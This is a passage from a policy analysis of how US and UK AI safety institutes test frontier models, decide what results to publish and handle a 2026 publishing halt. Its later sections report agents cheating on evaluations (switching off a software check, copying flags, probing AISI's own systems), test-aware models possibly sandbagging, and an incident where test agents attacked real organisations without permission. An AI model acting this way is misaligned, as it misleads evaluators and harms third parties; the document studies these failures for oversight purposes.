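Congress could write some of this help into law. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced in February, would have the centre produce resources for agencies to run their own evaluations. It would also include deployers in the centre's consortium and create "blue-teaming" capabilities, meaning independent security reviews and advice on repairs for organisations that need them. Such reviews and advice could suit the water utility better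 than another benchmark. The bill gives the centre no new enforcement power.

The bill would also let companies mark the information they provide as confidential. The centre could publish only combined figures that don't identify anyone. Companies would probably share more on those terms, but a bank might learn only the average of suppliers' own test results, not the results for the product it was thinking of buying.

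### Whether this speeds adoption or favours vendors

The main argument for such help is that it avoids repeated work. If 50 agencies want the same chatbot, each shouldn't have to write its own hijacking test. GSA expects its partnership with CAISI to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely. Dean Ball's hospital executive, who doesn't know how to check an AI system that updates health records, would benefit for the same reason. A shared test could also help a small supplier, which could prove its product once rather than to each buyer separately.

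The help could just as easily favour certain vendors. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek assessment, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices. A business reading the assessment might reasonably wonder whether it was meant to inform businesses or to promote American models.

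The later assessments are some evidence against outright bias. CAISI found that V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open-weight models. An office that only wanted to promote American products had little reason to publish either finding. The stronger criticism concerns which models CAISI tests and what it compares them with. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all three American models in the main score table are closed. The water utility can't run any of them on its own servers, so it would learn more from a comparison with an American open-weight model.

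In its other testing, NIST evaluates only technology that the owner has submitted, and it describes itself as a neutral party that doesn't choose which systems to test. CAISI, by contrast, tested GLM-5.2's open weights without needing Z.ai to submit them. Both approaches have drawbacks for deployers. A company can avoid NIST's other tests by not submitting a weak product. CAISI can test a product even if its maker objects, but politicians may influence which products it tests.

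Government purchasing carries a similar risk. FedScoop notes that the partnership with GSA came as the administration was trying to tighten control over AI outputs that don't align with its policies. If a benchmark for buying AI included political criteria, a vendor could lose federal customers for reasons unrelated to accuracy or security. Publishing the criteria would let suppliers and other buyers see whether any were political.

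An American hospital choosing between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can find scores for both in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, but they are there only for comparison with that Chinese model. CAISI also ran the capability tests with some of the two American models' safeguards switched off, whereas the hospital would get the public versions.

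## Informing the public and deciding what to withhold

A newspaper reader may want to know whether phone calls from her bank are about to become easier to fake, or whether her government spends enough on protecting hospitals, even though she usually has no AI model to fix or product to choose. Journalists need evidence to check companies' claims against, and legislators have to vote on budgets. These readers need a plain-language account of what AI can now do, how that compares with a person's work, how quickly AI is changing and how sure the testers are. Few of them have any use for a list of benchmark scores.

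### The UK institute's trends report

The UK institute, AISI, tried to meet this need with its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) calls it the institute's first public overview of the most advanced systems. Until then, AISI had mostly shared its results inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The overview draws on tests of more than 30 models over two years, using methods that ranged from automatically marked questions to trials in which people attempted a task with a model's help.

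The results on hacking are the easiest to understand. A legislator can follow them without knowing how the attacks work, because AISI sorted its tasks by the experience a person would need. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 percent of the tasks that suit an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and by late 2025 they completed half. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete a task meant for someone with more than ten years' experience.

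AISI also measured the longest hacking tasks that models could complete at least half the time, judged by how long the tasks would take a human expert. This limit rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour in mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound. Readers who missed that caveat would have expected slower progress than AISI reported in 2026, when the limit was doubling every few months and recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

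People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent on AISI's open-ended biology questions. The best models scored up to 60 percent higher, which is a score of about 61 percent (0.38 × 1.6). A journalist could easily misreport this as "60 points higher", which would mean a score of 98 percent.

Another biology result is more worrying and harder to report. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those who used a leading model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). But odds aren't the same as chances. If 20 in 100 people succeed with the internet alone, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which means about 54 in 100 succeed with the model, so their chance of success is 2.7 times as high. Printing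 both success rates beside the odds would help readers avoid confusing the two. Writing workable instructions is also easier than carrying them out.

AISI reported limits as well as advances. Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish. Their success rate in simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI had no evidence of a model trying this spontaneously. AISI found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

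Most obviously, AISI left out the names of models and developers, saying it wanted to show trends rather than compare them. A bank can therefore learn that some safeguards are 40 times as hard to beat as others, but not which developers made them. AISI also withheld the details of its most dangerous tests, warned that it might be underestimating what models can do, and asked readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

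The data cover only models released by October 2025, so they miss the jump in hacking ability the following April. In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still directed readers to the same report, and there is no sign of a second edition. AISI has published newer results separately, often naming the models, including an evaluation of GPT-5.5 and the July comparison of open-weight models, but readers would have to assemble the overall picture themselves. A short table of the same ten measures every six months might be more useful to them than another long report.

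### How sure the testers are

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, the Chinese model from July 2026, is a good example of stating a finding plainly and including its conditions. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no active defenders, carried no penalty for setting off alarms and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker. A headline such as "Chinese AI can hack companies" would omit these conditions.

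Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. A standard calculation puts its plausible success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so it would also be wrong to report that the model succeeds 10 percent of the time.

NIST published guidance on this kind of problem in February 2026. As Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, it separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions outside the set. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its accuracy on the set is exactly 70 percent. Its accuracy on similar questions is an estimate, and if the 100 are a random sample, the standard error is

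√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The plausible range is therefore about 61 to 79 percent, and a rival that scored 74 percent may be no better. NIST also describes more elaborate statistical models that can measure the uncertainty more precisely. A newspaper can print the range if the institute supplies it.

### Who else gains from a published result

Rival laboratories and foreign governments read published results, as do hospitals and criminals. If an institute reports that a new model can break into 30 of 50 common business programs, a rival laboratory learns that the skill is achievable, and a foreign government learns how far behind its own companies are.

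Publishing test results may also benefit the model's developer. AISI described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking tasks. A water company would read that as a warning, but a security software firm could read it as a recommendation. An institute can't stop a developer from repeating a true statement, but it can make the statement harder to use as an advertisement by reporting the model's weaknesses beside its strengths.

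An institute can also publish a test's results but keep the questions private, so that developers can't train their models on them. Scale AI did this in October 2026 with DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions, each about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67 percent right. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as possibly dangerous.

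### Four levels of disclosure

An institute could sort its results into four levels. The examples below are invented, apart from the first, which comes from AISI's trends report.

| Level | Example result | Who learns what | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The best models complete half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from a tenth | Everyone gets the result at once | Many defenders can plan with it, and it teaches no technique |
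| Delayed or summarised | A trick makes a popular chatbot explain how to prepare a poison | The developer gets the exact wording; the public later gets a summary | The developer needs time for a repair, and the wording would mostly help people who want the poison |
| Shared with affected parties | A model finds a way to open one brand of electronic hotel lock | The manufacturer gets the details, and hotels get instructions for a fix | A few organisations can solve the problem, and burglars could use the details |
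| Classified | A model corrects a mistake in the design of a nuclear weapon | Officials with clearance, and the developer's staff if they have it | Even the fact that the correction is right is secret |

Whether an institute should publish a finding depends mostly on how many people could use it to protect themselves and how much an attacker could learn from it. Embarrassment should not affect the decision. If the institute finds that a model invents medical advice, it should publish that finding even if a minister has praised the model.

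The institute also needs to move results between levels of secrecy. If a model finds a flaw in hotel locks, the institute can publish the finding once most hotels have updated them. Without a review date and an official responsible for the review, a temporary secret can easily become permanent. Even when results are classified, the institute can say, for example, that it tested a model for nuclear knowledge and passed the results to the officials concerned.

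Sorting results one at a time can miss the harm that individually harmless facts do when combined. The Pentagon relied on this argument in 2026 when its weapons testing office took its public reports offline. A defence official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses, according to Army Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The law requires the office to post its annual reports. Because the Pentagon had already cut the office's staff by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent, critics suspected that it wanted less scrutiny.

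The argument is somewhat persuasive for a warship, which may keep the same weakness for decades. It is weaker for an AI model that its developer will replace within months, and very weak for an open-weight model that the adversary can download and test. Taking down old reports also doesn't remove the copies that other governments have already made.

### What software security can offer

People who find flaws in ordinary software have had to decide what to publish for much longer than AI evaluators have. Many follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the manufacturer privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The finder publishes when a fix is ready or, in many cases, when the deadline passes without one. The deadline gives the manufacturer a reason to hurry, and customers eventually learn about the danger even if the manufacturer doesn't fix the flaw.

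This would work very well for the hotel lock flaw. Trump's June order already provides for a clearinghouse where organisations can share information about such flaws (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

A 90-day deadline works less well for findings about a model's general abilities. A developer can add a filter to its own chatbot, but it can't make a rival's model worse at hacking. If open-weight models are 17 weeks behind, waiting 90 days (about 13 weeks) would also leave defenders only 4 weeks to prepare. If an ability can't be fixed, the deadline should depend on how soon other people will have it.

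An institute also has less freedom to publish than an independent researcher. Although a researcher who publishes after a 90-day deadline may annoy the manufacturer, they can still buy its next product, while an institute that publishes against a developer's wishes might lose access to the next model before release. The institute would do better to agree on a publication deadline when it arranges access, before either side knows what the tests will find.

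### The American halt of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his order on testing advanced models, the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration put the order into effect (the article is also available in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Its anonymous sources named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of these officials. CAISI continued to test models internally.

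The article connects the halt to growing concern about national security after models such as Mythos arrived. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work, but her quoted statement didn't give a reason for the halt. Some officials thought he and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The same sources said White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, which would explain why it disappeared.

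A short pause in publishing was defensible because the order directed agencies to build a secret test of hacking ability, and CAISI could have published something in June that the NSA wanted to classify in July. But the reported instruction covered CAISI's model assessments in general, which also compare costs and show how easily a planted email can hijack an agent. Such results can help a charity choose software, and they give an attacker little that he couldn't learn by experimenting.

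Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also praised the NSA's expertise and asked for it and CAISI to work together. Budd wanted the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still let CAISI withhold some findings. The title of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits that qualification.

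### What the halt covered

CAISI was working on a new assessment before the end of the month and published the results in July, so the halt was not complete.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the halt |
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| 8 July | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
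| 17 July | CAISI publishes the assessment |
| 23 July | CAISI and the UK institute publish results for Kimi K3 |
| 3 August | The White House announces that its testing framework is final |
| 12 August | The two institutes update the Kimi K3 results |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |

CAISI (2026) gives both July dates for GLM-5.2 on its website. The full document is dated 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it on the day of publication. The document came out 38 days after the first report of the halt.

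One possible explanation is that the halt never applied to Chinese models, since the AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish assessments of them. But the Wall Street Journal mentioned no such exception, and a ban limited to American models would not have affected CAISI's published series.

CAISI published the assessment more than two weeks before the White House announced the framework, so the dates also don't fit the idea that the halt ended once the administration had carried out the order. Most likely, the halt was general, with permission for particular publications, though no official seems to have confirmed this.

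The two July publications also differ in how they report results for American models. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gave their scores, including those for writing software attacks. Six days later, the text on Kimi K3 gave only an average for the "most cyber-capable U.S. models", which was step 28.5 of the simulated attack, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 11 for GLM-5.2. Officials may have decided that named American results were too sensitive. But the British institute had left out names before, and the Kimi K3 results were preliminary, so the change may be unrelated to the halt.

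### Questions from Congress

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the block on CAISI's reports. But Khanna (2026) was mostly concerned that the latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. He wanted answers by 1 September.

He was right about GLM-5.2, since CAISI's assessment has no section on politics. The June halt can't fully explain the omission, because the assessment of V4 Pro a month earlier had focused on ability and cost. In 2025, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A student who asks a chatbot about Taiwan could use that information, and it is hard to see a security reason for leaving it out, since it wouldn't help anyone break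 into a computer.

Ten days before Khanna wrote, five Democratic senators sent a letter about how the administration decides to restrict access to advanced models. The copy from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) is addressed to six officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, from Senator Warner's office (2026), criticised the standards for judging a model's risk to national security. The senators feared that businesses would turn to Chinese models if they couldn't predict when Washington might cut off an American one.

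Senate Democrats asked for an unclassified answer to their questions about White House oversight of AI models, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. An assessment of a model could take the same form. The public part would describe roughly what the model can do, how it compares with a human expert and how uncertain the result is, and the annex would contain the attacks.

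By 8 November, AP reported that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that the White House hadn't answered AP's specific questions about the centre. It also said that staff were reporting informally to the White House, and that this had raised concern that officials might alter or mute the findings. AP's phrase is slightly too broad, because the centre had helped to publish incident practices and the DualChem test in October. But the centre seems to have released no new assessment of a particular model after July.

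The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November Cairncross's office declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The halt was supposed to last while the administration carried out the June order. As long as the framework stays secret, outsiders can't check whether it contains a rule on publishing test results, or whether the June instruction is still in force.

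## Tests, access and computing

A minister might ask an institute whether a new model could break into a hospital's computers. The evaluators can't attack a real hospital, so they have to build a test network that resembles a hospital's. They also have to choose the model's tools, decide how many attempts it gets and judge whether success in the test would carry over to a real hospital. Their answer depends on these choices and on how much access to the model the developer gives them.

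### From exam questions to simulated networks

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. A program can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers in minutes. Another AI model can mark open-ended ones, although somebody has to check its marking. Question sets show what a model knows, provided it hasn't seen the answers, so evaluators often keep some questions secret from developers. For example, CVE-Bench tests attacks on software with known flaws, and CAISI uses its own non-public version, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones.

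A model that knows a lot about hospital networks may still be unable to find its way through one. To test this, evaluators give it tools, such as a command line, and let it work as an agent on a task with many steps. AISI has 95 short hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The agent has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. Marking is easy because evaluators only have to check whether the agent submitted the right string. Agents can also be given tasks other than hacking. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, which matters to anyone trying to control access to those tools.

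In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73 percent success rate for the model on expert-level hacking tasks. Each of these tasks tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can sustain a long plan, AISI also builds simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company that AISI also used to compare open-weight models, an agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to take over all of it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

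Trials with people can show whether someone does better with a model's help. Evaluators assign volunteers at random to work with or without the model, then compare the results. If volunteers chose for themselves, those who picked the model might already be better at the work. Besides its study of virus instructions, AISI has run a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. Trials come closest to answering what a minister or an employer wants to know, but they are slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the results are ready.

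Most of these tests also need a human baseline. Chemists with doctorates or similar experience scored 48 percent on AISI's chemistry questions, so a model that scores 50 percent has matched the experts, even though the score sounds poor. Baselines for hacking are less reliable because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its short tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. If the experts estimate that a task takes eight hours and it takes four, a model that completes it will seem twice as capable as it is.

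### How hard the evaluators try

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools and settings that let a model perform at its best. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. The setting with the best evidence is the budget, usually counted in tokens. An agent has to stop when its budget runs out, even if it is one step from finishing.

AISI explains that raising the token limit used to make little difference to hacking results, because many models got stuck early. Newer models keep making progress, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100 million tokens AISI allows per run in its simulated networks. A low fixed limit therefore understates the ability of new models more than old ones, and can make progress look slower than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that higher limits change both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed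 of progress.

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens for its main measure of progress in hacking, so that it can compare models from different years. A fixed limit is sensible for tracking progress, but a hospital needs to know the most an attacker could get from the model. An institute could report one result at the fixed limit for comparison and another with as many tokens as it can pay for, as a warning.

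### Inspect and the reading of transcripts

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, software it released as open source in April 2024. The evaluator supplies the tasks, the instructions, the model's tools and a rule for marking. Inspect then runs the model and keeps a transcript of what the model did. AISI later released dozens of ready-made tests for Inspect, and tools for running agents in sealed environments.

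The US centre uses Inspect too. Shared software makes it easier for two institutes to test a model in the same way, as they did with Kimi K3, and for a university or a company to repeat a published test. But a fault in a shared test could affect everybody's results, so somebody should still build a few tests independently.

Transcripts can show why an agent failed when its score does not. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The reviewers found that some agents had refused the task and others had tools that malfunctioned, which scores alone do not distinguish from a lack of skill.

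Nobody can read that much text for every model. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which AI models read the transcripts using a list of known ways to cheat on each test. People then checked the successful cases the system found. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

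### Computing and secure facilities

Some advanced tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and evaluators waste many of them on questions they have already settled. If a model has solved a task 20 times out of 20, another 20 attempts will add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents optstop, a program that works with Inspect and ends a part of a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned runs without affecting the scores, though it would save less on tests with fewer unnecessary runs.

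Stopping a test early is riskiest when success is rare. If an agent breaks into a system once in 200 attempts, that one success may be the most important result of the test, and an evaluator who stopped after 50 failures would probably miss it. AISI's program therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent.

The computers also have to be secure, because criminals would like to steal an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and the model itself may escape. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a serious failure. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The AI agents in the test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. They had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off, which is normal for these tests. AISI later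 examined why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on.

AISI deserves some credit for disclosing this, and on 1 October it described security changes and remaining work. But the incident weakens the argument that a developer can safely hand a dangerous model to a government. Cutting off the internet would help and would also stop agents from looking up answers, but it would make the test less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. One compromise is to run most tests offline and allow internet access only through a monitored gateway, as the American guidance of October 2026 recommends for agents in general.

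### Testing without handing over the data

Some of the most useful tests would combine material that its owners can't or won't share. A hospital may have patient records it can't release, a developer model weights it won't release, and an institute test questions it keeps secret. In March, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software for secure computation between organisations (CAISI, 2026). The two organisations plan to study how to test AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the questions confidential.

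The hospital could run an approved test program on its own machines and send back only the score. Evaluators could also use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer would load the model, the institute would load the questions, and the enclave would release only the result.

These methods aren't routine yet. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect that such tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for instance, still need every party to be online at the same time. CAISI's agreement is a plan for research, so an institute that wants to test a large model now will probably still have to negotiate ordinary access.

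### What each depth of access can answer

The voluntary agreements with developers give an institute access, but how much can vary widely. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access, evaluators can send requests to the model and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of its inner workings, and "white-box" access gives a full view and allows further training.

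| What the developer provides | What evaluators can do | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Use the model as a customer would, within the usual limits | What can an ordinary user get it to do? |
| A version with reduced safeguards | Ask dangerous questions that the public version refuses | What could it do if someone got past the safeguards? |
| A partial view of its inner workings | See, for instance, the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Was a wrong answer a near miss? |
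| Full technical access | Study all its internal signals and train it further | Could a thief with the weights train the refusals away? |
| Internal information | Read the developer's own tests, training details and account of its safeguards | Did the developer miss something, and are its claims accurate? |

The public interface is a poor basis for a warning, because the model refuses some requests and usage limits may prevent evaluators from repeating a test often enough. A version with reduced safeguards solves much of this, and Charnock and colleagues still count it as black-box access. Grey-box access can reduce the number of runs needed. If evaluators can see that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, they don't need to ask the same question 100 times to estimate that figure.

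Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access and minimal information for a small update, grey-box access and substantial information for a significant jump in ability, and full access when the release decision depends on the results. They argue that deeper access reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. But developers have some reason to hesitate, because an evaluator can work out parts of a model's secret design from its word probabilities, and an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally pass knowledge between them. Temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that never release the weights would reduce these risks.

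How long evaluators have access to a model can matter as much as how deep that access is, because white-box access would be of little use if it ended before they had built the right test. AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three runs out of ten, then six

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, the first model to do so. AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished in 6 of 10 runs. These results alone don't show that the model had become twice as good at hacking in a month.

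Ten runs are too few to support that claim. If a fair coin lands heads three times in ten and then six times in ten, nobody thinks the coin has changed. The Wilson interval gives a range of success rates that could plausibly have produced a result. For a measured rate *p* in *n* runs, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 3 runs in 10, this gives

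(0.3 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × 0.175) / 1.384

or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10 it gives about 31 to 83 percent. The two ranges overlap between 31 and 60 percent, so both versions could have a true success rate of, say, 45 percent.

Two ranges can overlap slightly even when the evidence of a difference is good, so it helps to compare the results directly. Together, the two versions succeeded in 9 of their 20 runs. If they were equally good, the later one would still get 6 or more of those 9 successes about 18 percent of the time. Most statisticians would want a much lower figure before calling the improvement established.

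The number of runs needed depends on the size of the true difference. A standard approximation for each version is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates are 30 and 60 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 runs of each version. If the later version's true rate is only 45 percent, each version needs about 160 runs.

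At 100 million tokens a run, 80 runs could use 8 billion tokens, compared with at most 2 billion for AISI's 20 runs. AISI could learn more from each run by counting the steps completed, since an agent that stops at step 31 has done much better than one that stops at step 3. The April version completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The later version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, and no model had finished that range before. The results from The Last Ones can't establish this alone. Comparisons between companies need the same caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions people who doubt Anthropic's claims because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on various hacking tests. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, so this range can't show whether GPT-5.5 is worse than the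 later Mythos.

All 20 runs took place in the same invented company's network, so even 1,000 runs there wouldn't show how well the model would attack other networks either. To answer the minister's question about hospitals, eight runs in each of ten different networks would be more useful than 80 runs in one. In May, AISI had only two ranges, but it was building more and planned to add active defences.

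### Agents that cheat

An agent can pass a test without having the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes what CAISI found when it searched its old transcripts in 2025. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators built it. For example, the agent might find the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked, or fool the program that marks its work.

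GPT-5 found the flags for hacking puzzles in online walkthroughs. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was supposed to fix a bug that made a software check fail, but it switched off the check. GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it sent the server random data until it stopped responding, which would be a nuisance to the owner but takes very little skill.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. It occurred in at least 0.3 percent of transcripts on the hacking puzzles and at least 4.8 percent on CVE-Bench. The CVE-Bench rate is high enough to change how models rank. If a model scored 20 percent but 5 points came from cheating, it would rank above a model that scored 17 percent without cheating, even though its real score would be 15 percent.

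Newer models still cheat on evaluations. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. One agent, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, and set off a security alert.

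AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results. It believes that no undetected cheating has inflated them, but it can't be certain, because skilled enough cheating would look like honest success. Checking also takes time that could otherwise go to defenders, and sometimes the result is still unreliable afterwards. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

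### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might hide a skill by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

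This shows that an agent can discover who is testing it, but not that it would then behave differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, claims that recent models do adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training records doesn't solve the problem. The paper is political theory and relies on other people's experiments for this claim. If Rost is right, the deepest access that Charnock and colleagues propose would still be useful, but would guarantee less than they hope. AISI evidently takes the possibility seriously, since it has compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

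When a model can suspect that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it knew the network was fake. But if it declines to misuse a customer's password, it may have declined because it suspected a test. An institute should therefore be more cautious about evidence that a model behaves well than about evidence that it can do something difficult.

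### Questions that leak or wear out

Answers can leak inside a test even when its questions have been kept out of developers' training data. CAISI once found that agents had got an answer from a configuration file accidentally left within their reach.

Tests also wear out as models improve, and Esposito and Zhang combine the two problems in a formula for how well a question separates the best models from one another:

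*d* = φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *e*)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *e* is how predictable the question has become to them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. A question that becomes half predictable loses half its value. If the best models become much more able, φ falls towards zero and the question loses its value even if nobody has leaked it.

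AISI's short hacking tasks are near that point. Six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time within the token limit, and the sixth as well when AISI removed the limit. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't show whether either model could do one that takes three days.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a confidential pool of questions for current tests and publishing the procedures around it. An institute could publish how it writes the questions, who checks them and how it calculates the scores. It could also keep adding harder questions. It could let a few independent reviewers see the questions and report whether they are fair, without revealing any.

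### When failure doesn't mean inability

If a model completes a task, it can do at least that much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on its capability. A failure proves much less, because the model may have refused, run out of tokens, had a broken tool or been unlucky. By the Wilson formula, a model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to 28 percent.

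In April, for example, Mythos Preview couldn't finish the Cooling Tower range. AISI warned readers not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that involved ordinary computers. A month later, the newer version finished the range. A power company that had postponed its security work because of the April result would have been badly misled.

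### What a report should state

A reader who has never run a test can still judge one if the report contains a few plain facts:

- the exact version of the model and the date of the test;
- which safeguards were on, and how long the evaluators had;
- the tools and budget the model had;
- the number of different tasks and the number of attempts at each, with a range for the result;
- how people did on the same tasks, and whether that figure is a measurement or an estimate;
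- whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating;
- whether the best models are close to full marks;
- what a real situation would include that the test left out.

AISI does much of this when it explains its time measurements. In its set-up, with 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble AISI's own. A newspaper would probably shorten that, so the institute should write the short version itself. For the result of May 2026, it might read:

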